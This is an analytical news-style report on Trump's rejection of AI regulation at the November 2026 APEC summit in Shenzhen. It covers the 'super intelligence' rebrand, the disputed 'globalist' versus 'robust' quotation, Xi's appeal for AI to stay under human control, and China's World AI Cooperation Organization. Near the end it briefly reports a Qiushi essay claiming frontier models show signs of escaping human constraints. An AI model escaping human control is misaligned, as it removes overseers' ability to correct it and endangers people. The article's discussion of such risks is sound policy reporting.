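# Trump's rejection of strict AI regulation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

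## APEC, the Shenzhen summit and the term "super intelligence"

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposes regulation that would control or stifle artificial intelligence (AI), but said its "bad elements" need careful management. The same day, China's president, Xi Jinping, asked him to cooperate on AI safety risks and said that AI must stay under human control. The publicly reported parts of Trump's remarks included no executive action, bill or specific rule he wanted withdrawn, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The report draws on notes from the White House press pool, a small group of reporters who attend events and share their notes with other media.

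Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum that twelve governments founded in 1989 to ease trade and investment around the Pacific. It now has 21 members: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. APEC calls them economies rather than countries, which lets Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) take part alongside China. India and the European Union, whose AI Act is the best-known binding law on AI, are not members.

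APEC cannot pass laws. It works by consensus and voluntary commitments, so any member can keep a sentence out of a joint text, and a member that later ignores the text faces no penalty. Ministers and officials meet throughout the year, and the leaders meet once, usually near the end. The host changes annually. China hosted in 2026 and chose Shenzhen, a technology and finance hub in the south of the country, for the leaders' meeting.

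At the leaders' plenary, the leaders or their envoys sit together and speak in turn. They don't negotiate there. Officials have normally bargained over the wording of any joint statement well before then, and a plenary speech commits nobody, including the speaker. Meetings between two leaders "on the sidelines" are separate. The two best-known statements of the day were made at different meetings, so they weren't a debate in which one man answered the other. Trump spoke against regulation in the plenary, where Xi, by IANS's account, spoke about AI as an engine of growth. Xi appealed for coordination on safety at his own meeting with Trump, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

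### The meetings around the speech

Trump and Xi had already met twice that year. In May Trump went to Beijing, and the two governments set up a Board of Trade to handle selected commercial disputes. In late September Xi came to Washington for a three-day state visit, during which they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks about AI, which the White House expected to begin by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News saw no major breakthrough in any of this, but the analysts it cited thought the value lay in working groups that might stop a dispute from escalating.

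In the midterm elections of early November, Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress to the Democrats. The new Congress sits from January 2027, so when Trump went to Shenzhen, his party had only weeks left in control. The losses may also have affected what he wanted from China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who thought a farm deal would help Trump in the agricultural states. Chen also thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip export controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

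Xi met Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had shown no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. On the morning of 19 November the leaders posed for a group photograph and held their plenary. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports that Trump opened his plenary remarks with AI and mentioned that he would see Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, later that day. The meeting with Xi lasted an hour. The three-way meeting with Putin mostly covered subjects other than AI and ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons and for world peace. The Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) describes the summit as a backdrop to big power politics.

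Whatever Trump thought of Xi's ideas on AI, he had reasons to keep the tone friendly. He was due to host the Group of 20, a forum of large economies that includes China, in Miami in mid-December, and he and Xi expected to meet there for a fourth time. Their trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027. Ng describes a day of hand-holding and compliments, despite new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips.

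### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

Trump's plenary remarks were about "SI", short for "super intelligence". His administration uses the term for all AI, so readers who know its narrower meaning in AI research may misread it.

Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as the new name for AI at the United Nations in September 2026. He made it official on 29 September with an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he signed it after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord the same day. The executive branch must use the new terms and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old ones in any applicable setting, according to the order's text as quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a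 small website's running check on the order. This covers official letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The order set no deadline for agencies to switch, and documents already in circulation keep their titles.

The order did not change the law. It defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which applies until Congress writes another. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who works on privacy and AI, reached the same conclusion about existing definitions in *AI by any other name?* the day after the signing. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a statutory definition. The deadline was 28 November, nine days after the Shenzhen speech. When Trump said "SI" to the APEC leaders, the term therefore had the same legal meaning as "AI".

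*15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence very broadly, as any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. A spam filter would plausibly qualify. The definition does not require the system to be clever, let alone cleverer than people.

Researchers, by contrast, write "superintelligence" as one word and mean AI that far exceeds human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term common with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he used it for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in practically every domain that matters. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the industry currently uses the term in much the same way, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. People can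 debate how close any existing system comes to that, but under the administration's usage every AI system already counts.

The government's own website uses the term "super intelligence" broadly. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* covers faster permits for data centres, exports of American chips and models, AI lessons in schools, and a science programme from November 2025, which is ten months older than the name.

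Trump's stated reason for the change relies on the everyday sense of "super". "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in early December, in remarks that Giella quotes, adding, "Sometimes it might be too super." He has also called people who avoid the term "the enemy", but some federal agencies were still writing "AI". Giella's article spells Trump's two-word term as one word, as researchers do, which is how the two meanings get mixed up.

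A reader who takes "SI" in the researchers' sense will think that Trump was refusing limits only on some future superhuman machine, not on chatbots or hiring software, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' agreement of 29 September, is specifically about superhuman machines. Both readings are too narrow. But the broad meaning includes the narrow one, so a refusal to let anyone "control" AI in general also covers the case that worries people like Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon and that humanity could hardly keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

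China seems to have tolerated the term "super intelligence" without adopting it. According to CBS News, the White House said in its account of the September visit that both leaders had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who was asked about that account on 26 September. The spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties could go on exchanging views "to seek consensus", which suggests the matter was not settled. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same item, and English reports of Xi's plenary speech nearly eight weeks later have him using it too.

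### Four things "regulation" can mean

The word "regulation" in the speech is also ambiguous. Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation, and "globalist" would refer mainly to rules made abroad. "Regulation" can mean at least four different things, and a president's power over them varies greatly.

Governments can agree on international rules through a treaty, which under the US Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or through a declaration of principles, which needs no such vote and normally creates no legal duty. Trump told the plenary that "we won't allow that to happen", and he can largely keep the United States out of international rules by not signing them. Because APEC texts need consensus, an American refusal also prevents the other twenty members from issuing one in APEC's name, though they can still agree on rules elsewhere.

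A federal law comes from Congress and applies across the country. The president can veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Federal agencies write detailed rules under these laws, including rules on which advanced chips need an export licence, which is government permission to supply them to certain buyers. Executive orders, which people often confuse with federal laws, are the president's instructions to the executive branch. They must rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives him, and a later president can revoke them. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) is an executive order, number 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, although its title reads like that of a national AI law.

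Trump has the least direct power over state laws. State legislatures such as California's and New York's can impose duties on AI companies that do business in their states, and the president cannot veto those laws. Congress can displace a state law with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption, or a court can strike it down, but a presidential speech cannot override it.

The last of the four, a voluntary commitment, is a promise that companies make without a law requiring it. The White House accord is the main American example. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By Vance's account, the accord is an alternative to regulation, so Trump could sign it in September and denounce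 regulation in November without contradicting himself. Companies may not feel that the accord is optional, though. A company that hopes for federal contracts, or needs licences to sell its chips abroad, has good reason to keep a promise it made to the president, whether or not a statute would punish it for breaking that promise.

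## What Trump said about AI regulation, and the competing versions of his words

Trump discussed AI in one passage of a short speech and spent much of the rest on the American economy and trade agreements he expected to sign. News outlets agree on nearly all of the AI passage, but they differ on whether its most important sentence was about "robust" or "globalist" regulation. The first word would mean he was refusing strong rules in general, and the second only rules that come from abroad.

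### The passage in order

The fullest account in English is Adams (2026), *Trump, 80, Rambles in Error-Filled Speech to World Leaders*, an article for the American news site the Daily Beast that is hostile to Trump but quotes him at length. Adams dates the speech to Wednesday because it was still Wednesday evening in Washington when Trump spoke on Thursday morning in Shenzhen. *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, adds the opening line, in which Trump said the United States was proud to lead the world in SI.

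He called SI "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution". By Adams' account, he then paused and ad-libbed that this was "amazing when you say that" but seemed to be right, so the comparison was probably in the prepared text.

Trump then claimed the technology as an American invention. "Americans invented, we just invented SI," he said, and he credited it with prosperity and growth around the world. Adams objects that the British mathematician Alan Turing had asked in a 1950 paper whether machines could think. The objection is fair, but asking that question isn't the same as building the technology, and Americans have a strong claim to much of what followed. The field took its name from a proposal that four researchers in the United States wrote in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College. But no one country invented AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition program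 that did most to start the current boom in 2012, came from the University of Toronto in Canada. Trump's claim is more accurate if it refers only to the name "SI", which his administration had adopted two months earlier.

Trump also seems to have used the claim to argue against regulation. ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) presents it as one of his reasons, alongside the idea that people should cherish the technology. It would be a weak reason even if the history were right, because countries, including the United States, routinely regulate products that somebody else invented.

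Turning to the risks, Trump said he did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", in the wording of CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). "We have to watch it," he said, adding that people had to be careful with it and cherish it. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that "we have to be very careful in managing".

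The refusal came straight after that. In the version that IANS took from the White House press pool, it starts with "So", which makes more sense if it refers back to the tremendous potential and the warning about bad elements is an interruption. On its face, the warning would more naturally lead to a proposal for some control over those elements.

The reports even differ on where in the speech Trump discussed AI. Anadolu Ajansı says he opened with it, while Adams says he turned to it after boasting about inflation. The Taiwanese report *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (楊, 2026) places it between remarks on America's history as a Pacific power and the section on the economy. The order matters little, but the disagreement suggests how loosely reporters on a deadline can reconstruct a speech.

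### "Robust", "globalist" or "strict"

In the pool's version, as IANS reproduces it, Trump said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", then "or anything to control and stifle SI", and finished with "we won't allow that to happen, frankly". *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, has the same wording but does not mention the pool as its source. Both reports have "control and stifle", where the outlets that quote the other version in full have "or" instead of "and". The likeliest explanation is that both reports draw on the same notes. If so, they count as one source, a pool reporter who was probably typing while Trump talked.

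More newsrooms have "globalist" than "robust". Adams quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". ABC News and CBS News both have "globalist regulation", and ABC also has "control or stifle". For the Associated Press, Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, quote only the single word, reporting that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. Europa Press in Spanish and Anadolu Ajansı in Turkish have direct equivalents of "globalist regulation", "regulación globalista" and "küreselci düzenleme", neither of which is a plausible translation of "robust".

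Not all of these outlets are independent of each other. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026) also has "globalist", but it quotes CBS News, so it is not separate evidence for the word. The others may have shared a recording or a rough transcript. Still, three large American newsrooms printed the word under their own reporters' names, and Adams notes a pause and a departure from the script, which suggests access to a recording or something close to one.

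The two versions may differ because the words sound alike. "Globalist" and "robust" share a long "o", a "b" and a final "st", so someone in a noisy room could easily confuse them, particularly if Trump slurred the middle of "globalist". Either word could have been misheard as the other, but "globalist" seems to fit better. "Robust" is usually a compliment, and politicians who dislike regulation tend to call it burdensome or heavy-handed. "Globalist" is an established insult on Trump's side of American politics for people who would put international institutions above national governments, and it suits an audience of foreign leaders.

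The publication times do little to show which word Trump used. CBS News had "globalist" online by 11:50 Shenzhen time, and the Bloomberg article with "robust" was on the Indian site by 13:10. Adams' article, with "globalist", followed late in the afternoon. So neither word looks like a correction of the other.

"Strict" regulation is probably a translation of "robust" regulation, not a third version of Trump's words. 楊 writes that Trump opposed 嚴格監管, "strict supervision", and credits the account of the speech to *川普APEC演講* (2026), from the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times, a newspaper critical of Beijing. Chinese has a word for "globalist", so a translator who had heard it would have had little reason to write "strict". "Robust regulation" has no equally close equivalent, and "strict" is a sensible way to translate it. In English, IANS similarly paraphrases its own "robust" quotation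 as "stringent".

Other translations lose the adjective or change its tone. The South Korean report *트럼프 "AI 위험은 관리하되 성장 막는 규제는 반대"* (정, 2026) describes Trump as opposing regulation that would shrink the AI industry, which is compatible with either word. A second Russian newspaper, Vedomosti, describes him as opposing "global" regulation in *Трамп на саммите АТЭС выступил против глобального регулирования ИИ* (2026). That keeps the international sense of "globalist" but drops the insult to people who want worldwide rules.

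On this evidence, Trump more likely said "globalist", but the point is unsettled without an official transcript or a recording. After Trump spoke at an APEC event in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 29 October 2025, the White House released the official text on 14 November, according to govinfo, the US government's online archive of public documents. With the same sixteen-day delay, the Shenzhen text would be released on 5 December 2026.

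### What each version would rule out

Three measures a government might use on AI are a United Nations treaty that limits what AI companies may build, a state law such as California's that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans, and a US export licence for advanced chips.

"Globalist regulation" clearly covers the treaty, but it doesn't cover the Californian law or the export licence. Elected American legislators wrote the Californian law, and "globalist" would be an odd word for it even from its opponents. The export licence is a Washington rule whose whole purpose is to serve the American national interest as the government sees it.

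"Robust regulation" describes how strong a rule is, regardless of who wrote it. A treaty with inspections and penalties would count. The state law could too, if its duties are heavy enough. So could the export licence, since having to ask permission before making a sale is fairly robust regulation. In this version of his words, Trump was condemning a kind of rule that his Commerce Department had extended days before.

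"Robust" doesn't cover everything that "globalist" does, though. A UN declaration of good intentions that imposes no duties would be "globalist" but not "robust". Most international texts on AI are weak in this way, so a diplomat would want to know which word Trump used. If he said "robust", the United States might still sign a mild text, whereas if he said "globalist", even a mild text could be unwelcome because of where it came from.

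The second half of the sentence complicates this. In both versions, Trump also opposed "anything" to control SI. Taken literally, that covers all three measures, whichever adjective he used. But he can't have meant it literally, because it would also cover the export licences, and it's hard to see how anyone could manage the "bad elements" he had just mentioned without controlling something. Listeners have to narrow "anything" down, and the obvious guide is the phrase just before it. After "globalist regulation", it sounds like "or any other foreign attempt to hold us back", whereas after "robust regulation" it sounds more like a general objection to government interference.

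The pool's version also uses "and" where the other uses "or". With "and", the objection covers only something that both controls and stifles, so a licence that slows nobody down would be acceptable. With "or", control alone is enough to condemn it. The pool's version is therefore narrower in this respect, although its adjective is broader. A partly improvised speech shouldn't be read as closely as a contract, but the difference is a reason not to base a theory of American policy on either text.

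Europa Press and ABC News both quoted the word "globalist" but interpreted it differently. Europa Press understood Trump to be rejecting international rules that would limit the technology's potential. ABC News described him in its headline as rejecting AI regulation, without qualification, and its report connected the remark to his repeated position that current American laws go far enough. On that reading, he would be rejecting new federal laws too. This could be a fair account of his general views, but it goes beyond what "globalist regulation" means. ABC News also described him as rejecting rules on "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, which is too narrow because he was talking about "SI" in general.

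### What Trump left out, and the first reactions

In the quotations these outlets printed, Trump named no rule, bill or order and didn't explain what the "bad elements" were. He could have meant chatbots that harm children, AI-assisted hacking, lost jobs or machines that escape human control. These call for very different responses, some of them international. He also didn't say who should do the managing. "Managing" could describe a company's own testing or a government's law. It fits well with the voluntary commitments his administration prefers, but also with almost any other policy.

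He also didn't say who the "globalists" were, if that was his word. In the quotations, he does not mention the United Nations, the European Union, or China, the host, which was promoting international cooperation on AI. This vagueness made the refusal easy to deliver because every leader present could assume he meant somebody else.

Reporters initially reacted mostly through what they placed next to the quotation. In its first sentence, Bloomberg's article in Business Standard contrasts Trump's refusal with new American restrictions on access to advanced AI technology. Castillo and Kurtenbach draw a similar contrast with US limits on Chinese access, although their version of the quotation includes "globalist". That word makes the contradiction milder, because rejecting foreign rules is consistent with American export controls. Those controls are harder to reconcile with Xi's demand at the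 summit for open technology development, which Trump did not make.

Kommersant instead notes that the heads of leading AI developers called in September for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. It names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Some of the demand for restraint therefore comes from inside the industry Trump wants to protect. ABC News more briefly mentions tech leaders who have warned of dire consequences if research moves too quickly.

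The Epoch Times, as 楊 relays it, reports the speech alongside American sales in Southeast Asia, where the United States was promoting its technology through a programme to export "SI". The deals included a $37 million contract between the Philippine defence department and an American company, and a government cloud system for Malaysia. A data centre project in Brunei was expected to lead to about $1 billion in purchases from American suppliers. In that context, Trump's refusal was partly an effort to promote American sales, since rules that bind AI companies across the region would also bind American exporters.

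Adams was the harshest, under a headline that calls the speech rambling and full of errors. Adams contrasts Trump's enthusiasm with voters' unrest over data centres and their fears for their jobs, and also notes that Trump accused Democrats of an "AI Hoax" in September. The Daily Beast asked the White House for comment, but the article includes no reply. Much of Adams' criticism concerns economic figures, and the only claim about AI that Adams corrects is Trump's claim about who invented it. Neither Adams nor IANS quotes any other APEC leader responding to Trump's refusal.

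## What Xi Jinping proposed on AI

Xi spoke to business leaders, banquet guests, the APEC plenary and Trump in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. In the published accounts, he described AI as a danger only when he spoke to Trump. He presented it as a source of growth to the business leaders and the plenary, and did not mention it to the banquet guests.

### The speeches to APEC

Xi built his plenary speech around an "Asia-Pacific community" with four pillars (trade, connectivity, innovation and development) and gave AI a few lines under innovation. In the official English version, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged members to "encourage the broad application of AI". He asked for more digital infrastructure and "efficient, convenient and secure cross-border data flow".

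Cross-border data flow is the movement of information, such as payment records or AI training data, from one country to another. Governments often restrict it to protect privacy or national security. China is among the stricter ones, requiring companies to get an official security assessment before sending certain kinds of data abroad. The word "secure" lets Beijing keep that system while asking for freer movement in general.

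It's also the closest the speech comes to AI safety. The full Chinese text, which China's internet regulator republished from Xinhua, uses the term "artificial intelligence" twice and contains nothing on AI risks or human control. It was online by 10:29 that morning, so Xi had almost certainly settled on the wording before he heard Trump. Someone who heard only the two plenary speeches might have thought Trump was more worried about AI than Xi, because Trump at least mentioned "bad elements".

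Xi promised $20 million for APEC's "practical cooperation" but did not reserve any of it for AI, although some reports put the sum next to his remarks on AI. The sum is also small. The American contract with the Philippine defence department that The Epoch Times mentioned alongside Trump's speech was worth nearly twice as much. Xinhua's *Xi announces measures to consistently support Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2026) also lists a research centre in Shenzhen and new "cooperation institutions" for digital technology, data flows, clean energy and smaller businesses. It gives no budget or opening date for any of them and does not list AI, although "digital technology" could include it.

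The day before, Xi had given the keynote at the APEC CEO Summit, a business gathering held alongside the political meetings. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he praised the region's large AI models and its "unicorns", private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, and called for deeper cooperation on AI. He described China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving vehicles and delivery drones, where companies try out new technology in real conditions and then improve it. The full Chinese version has no safety language about AI either. The testing-ground passage instead recommends China as a place where new technology gets into use quickly.

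At the banquet that evening, Xi talked about Shenzhen's rise from a fishing village but did not mention AI in his toast. He closed the plenary the next day by calling development the broadest common ground for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community* (2026).

More surprisingly, all three texts omit the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body that China proposed in 2025 and founded in July 2026. Xi had promoted it to APEC leaders in South Korea only a year earlier. State media were still promoting it two days before the business summit, when *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua preview of the summit, called it a public good for AI governance. Tact is the most likely explanation. As host, Xi needed all 21 members to agree on a declaration, and the United States, the member most hostile to global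 AI bodies, was in the room. Trump had already left South Korea when Xi promoted the organization there.

### What Xi told Trump

The safety appeal comes from the Chinese readout, the government's own published summary of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud, and just before Taiwan.

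The readout is weaker evidence than a speech because Chinese officials chose what to include and put it in their own words. Nobody outside the room can tell how long Xi spent on AI, but the readout does show that Beijing wanted the public to know he had raised it. It includes Trump's remarks on Taiwan and on relations in general, but no reply from him on AI. He may have said nothing about AI, or Chinese officials may have left his answer out.

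Xi's request was also narrower than many headlines suggested. He asked for the two governments to coordinate and did not mention a treaty, a global regulator or limits on what companies may build. Trump could therefore agree to all of it while still opposing "globalist" regulation.

"Safety risks" is vague too, because the usual Chinese word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". It can refer to an accident, a cyberattack, a threat to the state or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. "Human control" is a little more specific, but it could mean that a person must approve a missile strike, that engineers can always switch a model off, or that the authorities supervise what AI systems do.

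China had used the phrase as early as October 2023, when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. By November 2026 the phrase was standard Chinese diplomatic language, and Xi would probably have used it whatever Trump had told the plenary that morning.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The same day, the government released a broader plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as an "international public good". Economists use "public good" for something that everyone can use without using it up, such as a lighthouse. Advanced AI isn't much like that now, because a few companies own the best models and the chips that run them are expensive.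 China's goal of making AI a public good appeals to countries that have neither the models nor the chips.

Xi presented the proposal at APEC in Gyeongju on 1 November 2025. He said AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and should serve people in every country. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* (2025), he said the organisation would provide public goods through cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards". He also offered to help APEC members close the "AI divide", the gap between places that can build and use AI and those that can't.

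Technological standards may matter most commercially of the three kinds of cooperation Xi listed. A standard is an agreed technical specification, such as how to test a model or how two systems exchange data. Companies whose products already meet it save money, while their competitors have to redesign theirs. A voluntary standard can therefore shift a market without a law.

Preparations sped up in the summer of 2026. At a press conference on 17 June, officials presented the organisation as a response to the Global South (roughly, developing countries), according to China's state-run international broadcaster CGTN (2026). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) links the same press conference to a white paper on making global governance "more just and equitable". AI is thus part of a larger Chinese argument that rich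 Western countries have too much say in international institutions.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Xi announced the organisation's creation the next day. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and gave a supportive speech. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The agreement sets up an independent organisation, not a UN body, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

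The founders came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so they did not include the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. Many governments that attended therefore did not sign. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined the signatories on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

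At least five of APEC's 21 members have therefore signed: China, Russia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam. Vietnam hosts APEC in 2027, so the forum's next chair will also belong to the organisation. But five is far short of the unanimity APEC needs, which is another reason the plenary would have been an awkward place to promote the organisation.

Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which sounds more powerful than the published aims suggest. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses consultation and the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a Moscow-based association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists aims such as expanding cooperation, widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems. An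 organisation can do all of this by running training courses, publishing guidance and holding meetings.

To act as a regulator, the organisation would need much more authority. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency sign separate agreements that let its inspectors check their nuclear material, and the equivalent for AI might be a duty to report very large training runs or to let outsiders test a model before release. The Chinese announcements include no such duties and no penalties. Even if members added them later, a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the organisation could not require anything of the US government or order an American company to change a model.

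It is unclear how the organisation will fund its work. Xinhua's reports on the founding give no budget, membership fee or voting rule. The $20 million that Xi pledged in Shenzhen was for APEC, a separate body. International organisations normally rely on contributions from their members, and a host government often covers much of the early cost. If China does so here, it will probably have the most influence over the organisation's work, whatever the formal voting rules.

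### AI law and official warnings inside China

China regulates AI at home, which makes Xi's foreign proposals harder to dismiss. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on training data, user complaints and content, and many must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated material. These requirements are legally binding and in some respects stricter than anything in American federal law.

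They focus mainly on what AI systems tell people, though. The 2023 rules require output to reflect "core socialist values", and they exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore build a dangerous model for its own use and remain largely outside the rules. This is a serious gap in protection against losing control of AI, because a model could cause harm before anyone releases it.

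The plan of 3 November 2026 might close that gap. China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That life cycle runs from design and training to retirement, so the standards could apply inside the laboratory. But these are still promises, and a general AI law has been on and off Beijing's legislative plans since 2023. How strict any new law is will depend on who must test the systems and what happens when one fails.

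Official language changed more sharply that month, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, and says outright that this could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

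Party officials read Qiushi to learn which ideas are acceptable at the top, so the essay's publication there suggests that people in the Chinese system can now discuss human extinction by AI as a serious policy problem. It doesn't prove that Xi agrees with every sentence, because the journal also publishes essays that explore a subject without announcing a policy. None of Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen went nearly as far as the essay.

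### Why Beijing is asking

People who follow Chinese policy explain Xi's proposals mainly in three ways: fear of losing control of AI, a wish to shape the world's rules and markets, and a wish for relief from American chip restrictions.

Sheehan's assessment supports the first explanation, although he was judging the language of one essay, not Xi's motives. The essay was published in Chinese for party readers, so it is less likely to be a show for foreigners. The planned life-cycle standards also fit this explanation, since they would impose costs on China's own companies. If Xi is worried about the most capable systems, it also makes sense for him to appeal to the American president, because most of the laboratories that build them are in the United States and China.

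Xi did little to warn other audiences, which counts against this explanation. When he had the Asia-Pacific leaders together, he spoke about wider use of AI. A government that believed the Qiushi warning would presumably want those leaders to hear it. Xi may have thought that APEC, an economic forum, was the wrong place, but he had called for "safe" AI there in 2025.

The Trump administration holds the second view, that China wants influence. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* three days before China proposed the new organisation. *America's AI Action Plan* has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies and accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. George Chen of The Asia Group was more neutral, telling CNBC in July 2025 that two camps were forming, with China preferring a multilateral approach and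 the United States building its own group.

The organisation's design supports this view well. It is based in Shanghai, its aims include wider access to AI, and Xi wanted it to work on standards. China also has plenty to sell. Xinhua put the 2025 value of the country's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion), across more than 6,200 companies. Xiong openly mixes diplomacy and business in a preview of the summit, praising a system in Malaysia that predicts durian growth and helps farmers get the fruit to Chinese buyers within 36 hours of harvest.

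Still, a bid for influence can benefit the countries it targets. The United States was promoting its own AI exports in Southeast Asia during the same summit, and a government in the region might reasonably want help from both. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in July that the organisation could become a leading international institution. He has his own reasons to want a seat there, since Kazakhstan is a founder and is unlikely to get a comparable seat in Washington.

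Most of the evidence for the third explanation, the chips, comes from Chinese officials. Reuters reported that Premier Li Qiang complained of a shortage of AI chips in the July 2025 speech in which he proposed the organisation. China protested against American restrictions at the first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the plenary for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation. He didn't mention chips or the United States, but Chinese diplomats regularly use this kind of language to object to export controls.

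A desire for chips would explain Xi's appeals for openness better than his appeal for safety. Nothing in the readout ties cooperation on AI risks to chip sales. If Xi only wanted chips, talking about machines that might escape control would be an odd way to get them, since American supporters of the restrictions could answer that a country shouldn't export dangerous technology. Safety talks might still help Beijing indirectly by making China look like a responsible partner, or by giving its officials a regular meeting where they can raise chip sales.

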